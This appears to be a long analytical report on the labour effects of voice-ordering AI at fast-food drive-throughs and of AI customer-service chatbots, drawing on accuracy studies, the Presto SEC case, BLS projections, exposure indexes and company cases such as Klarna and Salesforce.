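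Taco Bell's use of voice-ordering AI has grown more visibly. The chain had it in just over 100 restaurants in 13 states in July 2024, according to *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024). By October 2026 it had more than 890 in 38 states, using software from Omilia, according to *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (PYMNTS, 2026). That is about 30 new restaurants a month. McDonald's, a larger chain, was adding kiosks to almost 400 restaurants a month at the height of its kiosk rollout.

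Checkers and Rally's reported in December 2026 that its software was taking 1.1 million orders a month and that handoffs to workers had fallen by half since January. The chain plans to have the software at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. If it were already at 360, each would average about 100 orders a day, and the average would be higher with fewer sites. The fall in handoffs is harder to interpret without a starting rate, because a worker would still be constantly on call if the rate had gone from 40% of orders to 20%, but would rarely be interrupted if it had gone from 4% to 2%.

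Chick-fil-A has refused. In October 2026 its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, said the chain would keep people taking drive-through orders, Betz (2026), in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*, reported. The chain is exploring AI behind the scenes, but Cathy considers the conversation with the customer part of its hospitality. Its employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets, which makes the wait more tolerable, the Cornell researcher Alex Susskind told Sataua (2026), in *Who’s taking your fast food order?*

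This choice seems to work for Chick-fil-A. Its drive-through was the slowest of the 13 chains that Intouch Insight tested in 2026, at 7 minutes and 6 seconds per visit, yet 98% of the customers were satisfied. A chain with less friendly service would risk less by switching to software.

Restaurants also use the technology on the phone, where it can be harder to reach a person than at a drive-through, where a worker with a headset can step in. Susskind called a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain, and the software kept treating the order as two pizzas. He eventually went to the restaurant, where employees told him the system had a bug.

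### How often does it get the order right?

Companies report similar percentages for different measures. The McDonald's franchise owner said in June that 90% of orders had been "completed without human escalations", meaning no worker had to step in. In September, McDonald's said Archy's accuracy was above 90%, which should mean that the orders were right. These measures can differ because the system can complete a wrong order without help, and a worker can step in and get an order right.

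Intouch Insight, which sells customer-experience research to restaurant chains, provides the best outside evidence. In June and July 2026, it sent mystery shoppers on 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly had voice-ordering AI, and compared the results with ordinary visits to the same chains.

| | 2026 result at restaurants with voice-ordering AI | Comparison |
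|---|---|---|
| Accurate orders | 90.8% | 82.5% at AI restaurants in 2025 |
| Total time | 5 min 14 s | 5 min 15 s at the same chains |
| Offered something extra | 79.2% | About 59% at the same chains |
| Satisfied customers | 94.2% | 93.8% across all 13 chains |

AI took part in 92 of the 120 visits, so a person handled the whole order almost a quarter of the time. Some restaurants may have switched the software off, or the list of sites may have been wrong. Either way, a count of restaurants with the software probably overstates how many orders AI takes.

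The accuracy figure also seems to include those visits, because 90.8% corresponds to 109 correct orders out of 120, and no whole number of correct orders out of 92 gives that rate. It therefore describes restaurants that have the software rather than the software alone. With only 120 visits a year, the improvement since 2025 falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but it is large enough to take seriously.

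People make plenty of mistakes too. Across all 13 chains in the main study, 89.3% of orders were accurate, and the best chain, Starbucks, reached 96%. Better speech recognition can't prevent some of these mistakes, because they happen in the kitchen after the software or the worker has taken the order correctly, such as when somebody bags coleslaw instead of fries.

Restaurant Dive reported that AI orders were 21 seconds faster than others in 2025. The 2026 comparison shows no gain, but the two may not be comparable, because total time includes the wait before ordering. Nearly 30% of customers had to repeat part of their order in 2026, compared with 34% of those ordering from AI in 2025, and about 20% found the software difficult to deal with.

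Of the 92 orders that AI started, it finished 77 alone and handed off the other 15, or about 16%. In an earlier test by Intouch Insight, in May 2025, the handoff rate was 22%. It ranged from 3% at Bojangles, a chicken chain, to 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. The 2026 visits covered Burger King instead of Bojangles, so the improvement at Taco Bell and Wendy's may be larger than the overall drop from 22% to 16%.

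PYMNTS cites a much lower figure from the trade magazine QSR, which reports that AI at the same three chains completed only 40% of the orders it handled without an employee's help. This is difficult to reconcile with Intouch Insight's count of 77 orders, which is 84% of 92 and 64% of 120. QSR may have used a stricter definition of help. It also reports that the rate had doubled in a year, so the sources at least agree that it was rising.

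### Why the last few mistakes matter

If a drive-through takes 500 orders a day, software that gets 90% of them right leaves 50 to fix, while software that gets 98% right leaves 10.

| | 90% right | 98% right |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to fix per day | 50 | 10 |
| Average time between them | 19 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Time spent fixing them, at one minute each | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Order-taking time saved | 7.5 hours | 8.2 hours |

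The better software saves only another 40 minutes of work a day. In both cases, a worker has to be able to step in within seconds for all 16 hours, because mistakes are unpredictable and drivers won't wait long at the speaker. That worker can pour drinks or pack bags in the meantime, so the restaurant gains useful time, but it can't simply cut 7.5 hours from the schedule.

If the only problem is a misunderstood order, though, the helper can work remotely. Suppose a restaurant gets 60 orders in its busiest hour and each misunderstood order takes a minute to fix. The fixes take 6 minutes in total if the software gets 90% of orders right, and 1.2 minutes if it gets 98% right. If the chain wants a remote helper to be free at least 80% of the time, one person can cover two restaurants with the weaker software and ten with the better one.

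That difference could determine whether remote help is worth paying for. A helper shared between two restaurants adds 8 paid hours a day to each restaurant's total, more than the 7.5 hours the software saves. A helper shared among ten adds 1.6 hours to each, while the software saves 8.2. A large team could cover more restaurants per person because the restaurants wouldn't all need help at once, and a company could hire helpers where wages are lower.

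Remote help works only if someone notices the mistake while the driver is still at the speaker. If the driver finds the wrong burger in the bag at the window, a worker on site has to fix it. In 2025, accuracy on AI orders rose from 83% to 90% when an employee stepped in, MediaPost reported, which suggests that many mistakes went uncorrected when nobody did.

### Remote workers behind "automated" orders

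Presto Automation, a California restaurant technology company, used remote workers much more heavily than this and called the result automation. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found that Presto had misled its investors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the system worked.

Until September 2022, all of Presto's installed systems ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, which Presto didn't adequately disclose. Presto then introduced its own version, which turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who had to enter every order. The software then read a confirmation to the driver.

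A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders by itself, but people still entered about 70% of orders. Presto had told investors that its product eliminated human order-taking and that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, a figure that counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023, one executive had objected internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

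In August 2023 Presto was still advertising orders "without any human intervention", but four months later it had changed the phrase to "without any restaurant staff intervention", Gizmodo reported. The company settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no penalty, according to Perera (2025) in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*.

For a restaurant manager, Presto's product could have the same effect as true automation, because the restaurant's own staff no longer had to take orders. But someone else was still doing the work, so the product could inflate the restaurant's output per paid hour. Self-service pumps did much the same for fuel stations by shifting work to drivers, although drivers weren't paid for it.

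The case is also a reason to be cautious about handoff rates in general. A customer at a speaker can hear a restaurant employee take over but can't tell when a remote worker is typing the order. So the 3% handoff rate at Bojangles, which uses Hi Auto, doesn't establish that software handled the other 97% of orders alone. The SEC found that Presto's executives understood Hi Auto's earlier system to have some human support. That isn't evidence that Hi Auto relies on people now, but buyers and researchers should ask any supplier how many orders involve a person, either at the restaurant or remotely.

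### Paid hours, turnover and pay

No independent study appears to have compared paid hours, turnover or pay at restaurants with and without voice-ordering AI. Almost everything known about its effect on workers comes from the chains and their suppliers.

The most specific figure comes from McDonald's, whose finance chief, Ian Borden, said that Archy could eventually save at least 50 labor hours a week in a typical restaurant (Durbin, 2026, *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*). He said the company doesn't intend to reduce staffing, and that employees could spend the time on hospitality or on tasks such as breading chicken by hand.

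Fifty hours is a believable estimate of time spent taking orders. The 500-order restaurant above would save 52.5 hours a week if software handled 90% of its orders. It would save about 37 hours if software handled 64%, the share that AI finished alone across Intouch Insight's 120 visits.

Displacement could occur even if Borden is right that nobody's hours will fall. If McDonald's would have added breaded chicken anyway, it can move order-takers into the kitchen instead of hiring people to prepare the chicken.

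McDonald's also wants ArchIQ, together with savings on supplies and marketing, to add about $100,000 a year to each US restaurant's cash flow. At the median fast-food wage of $14.65, 50 hours of work a week cost about $38,000 a year. If restaurants keep those hours, the money has to come from higher sales or other savings. For an owner who falls short of the target, cutting those hours would be an obvious way to make up the difference.

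Even if all of the roughly 14,000 McDonald's restaurants in the US each cut 50 hours of labor a week, the total would equal about 17,500 full-time jobs, or only about half a percent of the country's 3.8 million fast food and counter jobs.

Higher sales could offset some of the loss. Like kiosks, the software offers customers extra items more consistently than people do. But the only sales result from Taco Bell is its supplier's statement that sales at restaurants with the software are "on par or better", which could mean no gain.

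Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, says the software makes workers more likely to stay because it makes the job easier. Omilia reports early signs of lower turnover. Neither company gives a figure that outsiders can check, and both benefit from making the claim. It is still plausible, because taking orders over a headset during the dinner rush is stressful, and the supermarket cashiers in Singapore valued being rid of a task they disliked. Workers who have to help confused or annoyed customers may feel differently, like the self-checkout attendants who mostly dealt with problems.

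There is even less evidence on pay. None of these companies has reported whether workers at restaurants with the software earn more or less per hour. McDonald's executives say customer satisfaction is higher at the test sites than nationally, but that doesn't show whether workers share in any gain.

Some chains are using AI to supervise workers' conversations with customers instead of taking them over. Fortune (2026) reported that Burger King was testing a headset assistant called Patty in 500 restaurants in early 2026. Patty coaches staff and listens for certain words to track how friendly they sound, so they keep the task but have less privacy. Burger King calls the friendliness tracking one of many signals for managers.

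If restaurants cut hours, they can probably avoid layoffs. In August 2026, 3.5% of workers in American hotels and restaurants quit, the highest monthly rate of any industry, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by PYMNTS. At that rate, a restaurant with 20 employees loses about eight a year. It could cut 50 weekly staff hours in about three months by not replacing two people who each worked 25 hours a week. If voice-ordering AI does reduce quitting, those cuts would take longer.

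## How good were earlier forecasts for cashiers and food workers?

Forecasts of automation in these jobs go back well before voice-ordering AI. The best known, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers and gave cashiers a 97% probability of computerization. Thirteen years later, US employers still employ about 3.1 million cashiers. Whether the estimate was wrong depends on what the 97% meant.

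### A probability without a date

Frey and Osborne first worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each one. They then used O*NET data on nine characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. These represented three things that machines did badly at the time: handling objects in cluttered places, being creative, and dealing with people.

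A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that gives similar cases similar scores, learned how the labels related to the characteristics. It then scored 702 occupations. In simplified form:

probability of computerization = chance that a job belongs with those labeled automatable, given its nine characteristics

A score of 97% therefore means that a cashier's job closely resembles the jobs that the researchers thought a machine could do, not that 97% of cashiers will lose their jobs. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations that scored at least 70%. Frey and Osborne didn't specify the number of years, though they suggested perhaps a decade or two, and they didn't try to estimate how many jobs businesses would automate. Other writers have often repeated the 47% as though it were a forecast for the next 10 to 20 years.

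The table lists some of the scores alongside later job counts. The figures for telemarketers, hosts and dishwashers come from *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51%, 2019–2024 |
| Cashiers | 97% | −7%, 2011–2025 |
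| Restaurant hosts | 97% | +1%, 2019–2024 |
| Counter attendants | 96% | +2%, 2023–2024, counted with fast-food workers |
| Waiters | 94% | No good figure; 2.28 million jobs in 2025 |
| Fast-food workers | 92% | +2%, 2023–2024, counted with counter attendants |
| Dishwashers | 77% | −8%, 2019–2024 |

Telemarketers and restaurant hosts had almost the same score, but half of telemarketing jobs disappeared in five years while the number of hosts barely changed. A restaurant can take bookings online and still want a host to greet customers.

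Broady and colleagues compared 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in those that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk and by 6% in those rated moderate-risk, while low-risk occupations did better than both. These averages count every occupation equally, regardless of its size. In the high-risk group, the number of people working as models rose 131%. Without that occupation, the group's average decline would have been about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

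The scores therefore seem to contain some information about which jobs would do badly, but very little about how badly or how soon. The comparison also leaves out cashiers, waiters and fast-food workers because it covers only occupations at the two extremes of a separate AI index.

### Ten-year projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes forecasts that are easier to check. Every year it projects how many people will work in each occupation ten years later. The table shows recent projections. The two older cashier projections come from the websites New Bearings and Tools for Humans, which quote the Bureau. The newest fast-food entry comes from O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, which gives a growth category rather than a number.

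| Period | Cashiers | Fast food and counter workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | −11% (−353,100) | +5.7% (+212,500) |
| 2024–34 | −9.9% (about −313,000) | +6% (+233,200) |
| 2025–35 | −6.5% (−200,600) | Faster growth than average |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has consistently expected cashier jobs to shrink and fast-food jobs to grow, even though workers in both take payment from customers. In *Cashiers*, published in August 2026, the Bureau expects retail sales to rise but self-checkout and online shopping to reduce the need for cashiers. In the 2024–34 edition, it attributed the expected growth in fast-food jobs to a growing population that keeps eating out and ordering in, and to more restaurants opening. It also described food-serving workers as "essential to the operation of a food-serving establishment".

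The latest edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* still ranks cashiers first, ahead of office clerks and customer service representatives, but the outlook is less pessimistic than before. The previous edition implied about 2.84 million cashiers in 2034, and the new one projects 2.91 million in 2035.

That revision is surprising because cashier jobs have been disappearing faster than either edition projects. The Bureau's employer survey shows a loss of about 59,000 jobs a year between 2017 and 2025, while the new projection averages a loss of 20,000 a year. If the faster decline continued, there would be only about 2.5 million cashiers in 2035. The new projection will hold only if the decline slows. There are reasons to expect that, since the years since 2017 include the pandemic and a rapid expansion of self-checkout.

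The forecast for fast-food cooks changed even more. According to the careers publisher Vault, the Bureau expected their number to fall by 14% between 2023 and 2033. Two annual editions later, O*NET OnLine lists the occupation as growing, though more slowly than average.

In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns readers against relying on the exact numbers and advises them to look at the direction and relative size of the changes instead. It also says that it is generally conservative in adjusting for new technology, doing so, for example, when there is convincing evidence of a lasting structural change. This protects the projections from hype but may also make them slow to reflect a sudden change.

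### How to score a forecast fairly

A forecast needs a date and a measurable outcome, so "There will be 2.91 million cashiers in 2035" is a better forecast than "Cashiers will lose out to machines." Even the better one omits how many hours those cashiers will work.

The forecast should also be more accurate than the simplest alternative, assuming that nothing will change. None of the projections above has reached its final year, and the Bureau doesn't project the years in between, so the figures in the table are based on each projected change happening at a steady pace.

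The Bureau projected that employment of food and beverage serving workers, most of whom are fast food and counter workers, would grow by only 2% from 2022 to 2032. CareerFitter's *Food and Beverage Serving or Related Worker* lists 4.5 million of these jobs in 2022.

| Projection | Period checked | Expected change | Actual change | Error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-serving workers, 2022–32 | 2022–2024 | +18,000 | +530,000 | 512,000 | 530,000 |
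| Fast food and counter workers, 2023–33 | 2023–2024 | +21,000 | +62,000 | 41,000 | 62,000 |
| Cashiers, 2024–34 | 2024–2025 | −31,000 | −51,000 | 20,000 | 51,000 |

All three projections got the direction of change right but underestimated its size. The cashier projection was the most useful, with an error about 60% smaller than that of assuming no change. The 2022–32 food-serving projection was hardly better than assuming no change. It predicted far too little growth, with 4.6 million jobs expected in 2032, when the group already had 5.0 million by 2024.

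One or two years of data provide only a limited test of a ten-year projection, and changes in how the Bureau estimates employment could explain part of these errors. In 2022, restaurants were also still rehiring after the pandemic.

Because of the pandemic, the choice of starting year can reverse a result. Broady and colleagues compared employment in the occupations where AI seemed most and least applicable. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in the most applicable group and fell by 1% in the least applicable, so AI appears to be good for jobs. Between 2021 and 2024, it rose by between 7% and 8% in the most applicable group and by 10% in the least applicable, so AI appears to be slightly bad for jobs.

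The least applicable group includes many manual jobs, which the pandemic hit harder, so much of its growth after 2021 was recovery. Measuring from 2019 avoids counting that recovery as new growth, but the results still reflect any lasting changes in how people shop and eat. A fair test would therefore also compare cashiers with workers whom the pandemic affected similarly but self-checkout could not replace, though such a group is hard to find.

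### What exposure indexes predict

Most recent estimates for generative AI measure exposure and, like Frey and Osborne's scores, have no date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026, combines five of them. Three are theoretical. Two of these are based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and the third on whether AI can do things that call on the abilities a job requires. The other two draw on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

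The Bureau ranked every occupation on each index. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks, then used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the very high group, including customer service representatives.

Cashiers and food workers generally score much lower:

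| Occupation | Exposure to generative AI | Bureau's projection for 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Very high in the Bureau's categories | −5.3% |
| Cashiers | 8.5% on Anthropic's index | −6.5% |
| Waiters | 0.18 out of 1 on a theoretical index, where the middle occupation scores 0.36 | +2% |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.37 on Microsoft's index, among the 40 highest | Average growth |

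The cashier score comes from Tools for Humans and the waiter score from CareerFitter. CareerFitter also reports that the UN's International Labour Organization rated one food-and-drink serving occupation "not exposed" in its 2025 index. The projection for waiters comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and Waitresses*.

Microsoft researchers matched 200,000 Copilot conversations from 2024 to work activities and used the results to score occupations. Restaurant hosts scored almost as high as telemarketers (0.40), while dishwashers scored 0.02. Hosts scored high because they answer questions and give information, which Copilot does well. But Copilot can't lead a family to a table, and the score doesn't measure how much that matters to a restaurant.

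Cashiers show a more serious problem with using AI exposure to predict job losses. Their exposure scores are low, yet the Bureau expects them to lose more jobs than any other occupation. Both can be true because the main threats to cashiers are self-checkout and online shopping, and neither needs a language model. An index of what AI can do doesn't capture work that shifts from employees to customers.

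The indexes may also miss voice-ordering AI. Ordering a burger from Taco Bell's software doesn't create a Copilot conversation, so it adds nothing to the Microsoft score for counter workers. The Bureau says its theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and that its sources treat each task as independent. Drive-through tasks depend on one another, because someone still has to be available when the software gets an order wrong.

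For these reasons the Bureau says that an exposure category is not a forecast of employment, wages, adoption or worker replacement. The indexes are useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but not for estimating how likely a restaurant worker's job is to exist in 2030.

### Customer service may be declining faster than forecast

The dated forecast for customer service representatives, who answer questions and handle complaints, often by phone or chat, is the most likely to underestimate job losses. In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics already expected limited demand for them. In the newest edition, it projects a loss of 141,800 jobs between 2025 and 2035.

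The Daily Herald reports that employment in the occupation fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. The projected decline averages 14,000 jobs a year, so the projection will hold only if the decline slows by almost 90%.

It is too early to call the projection wrong, because the loss came before the new projection's starting point and the two numbers come from different data series. Companies may also have cut these jobs for other reasons, such as moving call centers abroad. But the fall is part of a wider pattern. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI lost 0.2% of their jobs that year, while total employment grew 0.8%.

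A gap of one percentage point over one year is weak evidence about AI in general, but the fall in customer service is large enough to take more seriously. Customer service workers do much of their job by talking and typing, so software can complete some requests without a worker. Counter workers, however, still have to hand over food even if they no longer take orders.

### Too little progress, too much displacement

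Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI itself, mostly underestimating its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

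Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones, but some were still very inaccurate. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

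Use of AI also grew faster than most forecasters expected. They thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd notes, however, that most of them, including him, didn't expect large effects on employment by now, and they were right.

Warnings about kiosks instead overstated job losses. In 2016, Ed Rensi predicted heavy job losses in fast food, but he gave no number or date, so his forecast can't be scored strictly. Industry growth can also hide some displacement. Still, quick-service and fast-casual restaurants had more jobs in 2024 than before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with rapid mass layoffs.

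A forecast can underestimate what software can do and still overestimate how much work it displaces. Suppose someone expects software to be able to do 20 of every 100 hours of order-taking, and assumes that restaurants will cut all 20. The software can actually do 60, but only a tenth of restaurants install it, and they cut half of the hours it saves. Across all restaurants, that removes 3 of every 100 hours. The forecaster expected a third of the actual capability and almost seven times the actual displacement.

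Todd's results are a good reason to expect software to be more capable than most people predicted. But a forecaster who therefore tripled the estimate of lost hours would have expected 60 hours to disappear instead of 3.

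## Does the kiosk record carry over to generative AI?

McDonald's took about nineteen years to put kiosks in half of its American restaurants, and nobody has shown that they reduced the number of restaurant jobs. Generative AI might spread through front-line service just as slowly, or it might avoid most of the obstacles that slowed kiosks. Call centers are the best place to test this because their workers don't also have physical tasks such as cooking.

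### The case for slow displacement

The best-known general argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption, which requires people and organizations to change how they work. In the abstract of a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive labor, but argues that the real bottlenecks come after the technology works and that its effects will unfold over decades.

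Kiosks fit that account well, since remodeling schedules, cash payments and kitchen systems delayed their adoption long after the screens worked. A company that buys a support chatbot has similar problems. The software needs access to order records and permission to issue refunds, and the company has to decide who is responsible when the chatbot refunds the wrong person.

Most jobs, like those at a burger counter, combine many tasks. Neely (2026) argues in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* that AI automates tasks rather than roles, so almost no job disappears whole. He was writing about Australia's largest bank, which has split every role into tasks to show staff which other roles they could move into. A manager could use the same breakdown to combine the remaining tasks of three jobs into two, so having a mix of tasks protects workers only until an employer regroups the tasks.

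Displacement also slows because somebody still has to be on call for cases that software can't handle, as at the drive-through, and because some customers will insist on a person.

Demand can rise too. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when he said it. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. One hospital is weak evidence, and a radiologist's job is very different from a cashier's, but the case shows that heavy use of AI in an occupation doesn't have to shrink it. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a similar argument about software engineering, the profession where they think AI is most capable.

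### The case for fast displacement

Kiosks spread slowly partly because restaurants had to buy and install expensive hardware. A company whose customers already write to it in a chat window can have software answer them without installing any physical equipment.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI customer service assistant in February 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the company's total, according to Customer Experience Dive. Self-checkout took about 35 years to reach 30% of American grocery transactions. The comparison is a little unfair because Klarna is one company and must have spent time preparing, but no supermarket chain could have installed machines in all its stores that quickly.

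Software can also improve after installation. A kiosk bought in 2017 did much the same job in 2020, whereas a company can replace the model behind its chatbot for every customer at once. By May 2026 Klarna's assistant was handling 80% of chats, according to WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026). That cut the share left for staff from a third to a fifth, so total chats would have to grow by two-thirds for staff to handle as many as before.

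Generative AI can handle some of the problems that kiosks leave to staff. If a customer's problem isn't on the kiosk's menu, a worker has to come over, but a language model can ask what went wrong, look up the order and offer a refund. In June, the business software company Salesforce agreed to buy the chatbot maker Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce claims in its press release that Fin's software resolves complex queries by chat, email and phone, which kiosk makers couldn't have claimed about their products.

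Unlike a kiosk, a chatbot also doesn't shift work to the customer. Asking a chatbot to change a delivery address takes no more work than asking a person. Customers therefore have one less reason to refuse, and more of the labor saving is real.

Some critics think any comparison with earlier machines is misleading. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone, a point that applies to both sides. Most observers didn't foresee AI companions, for example, and many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which it largely hasn't done. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, cheap installation makes fast displacement possible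 but doesn't establish that it will happen.

### AI that helps support agents

AI can reduce the number of support agents a company needs without replacing any of them outright. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that newer and less-skilled agents gained the most, the best agents gained little, and fewer agents quit.

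If agents resolve 14% more issues per hour, the same issues take about 12% fewer hours. A call center with 500 agents would then need about 439, unless it received more calls. But the study measured productivity and doesn't show that the company cut any jobs. Its first version dates from 2023, so the AI assistant it examined was much weaker than current ones.

The result may not apply to every kind of customer support. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service operations, points out that the earlier study covered long, complex conversations with business customers. It also presents evidence that AI can disrupt how the best agents work. A manager who assumed that every agent had become 14% faster might cut too many jobs.

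Companies report much larger gains. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request. L'Oréal's tools cut the time advisers spend on each case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). At that rate, an adviser could handle 2.8 times as many cases in the same time. Some of the gain probably comes from no longer having to click through the 15 screens, which better ordinary software could also have achieved.

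### Fewer young workers on the payroll

If AI were replacing customer service workers, payroll records should show it early. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers, to track employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to language models.

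Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. The data show no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy. When the first version of the paper appeared, ADP Research named customer support as one of the occupations where early-career employment had fallen.

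The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed jobs left or lost their jobs more often than before. The supermarket manager Barry described saving labor with self-checkout in the same way, by not replacing everyone who left, so the older record seems to carry over on this point.

The declines also appear mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, which makes AI a more plausible cause.

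Still, the evidence that AI caused the gap is not strong. Employment growth among young workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher.

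Young graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so this problem is less of a concern for customer service, where many jobs don't require one.

Other economists have raised further doubts. Frank and colleagues, and Iscenko and Curto Millet, found that exposed and unexposed occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT. Rodgers and Kassens describe a labor market with little hiring and little firing, which is hard on anyone looking for a first job. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept several of these points in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.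 They also say their estimates have become more sensitive to how they adjust for changes in each company's overall hiring, and they call the findings descriptive rather than causal.

The paper has little bearing on restaurants because it covers only full-time workers and underrepresents retail and food service. For call centers, it is moderate evidence that something has reduced entry-level hiring, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

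### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Three companies became well known for cutting customer service staff because of AI. Two of them partly reversed.

| Company | Cut | What happened next | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Laid off workers and paused hiring in 2024 | Resumed hiring human agents in May 2025 | AI handled 80% of service chats by May |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Planned to cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 | Reversed the decision and called it an "error" | More than 1,000 job cuts by the union's count, many of them in technology |
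| Salesforce | Reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 by September 2025 | Stopped routinely replacing support engineers who left | Agreed to buy Fin in June |

Klarna's reversal was smaller than it sounded. According to Customer Experience Dive, customers had complained of generic answers, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester said the company had "overpivoted". Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to reach a person. But he said the headlines about a failed experiment were wrong and that AI was getting more of the work, OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that he still expected the workforce to shrink as people left.

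In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million. Yet Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. Active users had grown 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. At the earlier cost per user, Klarna would have spent about $55 million. The assistant was already running in 2024, so this comparison leaves out any savings it had produced by then.

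Much of the displacement may have happened outside Klarna. The company uses thousands of outsourced agents, and one aim of its new hiring was to replace them. If AI took over work done by another firm's employees, the loss wouldn't appear in Klarna's own staff numbers. Klarna reported that its staff fell by 49% between late 2022 and late 2025 while revenue rose 104%, but the staff figure covers the whole company and a period that starts more than a year before the assistant launched.

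Salesforce is the clearest case of large-scale displacement. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI and people were each handling about 1.5 million customer conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). The support team was 44% smaller, which is close to what one would expect when AI handles half the conversations in a job that consists almost entirely of conversation.

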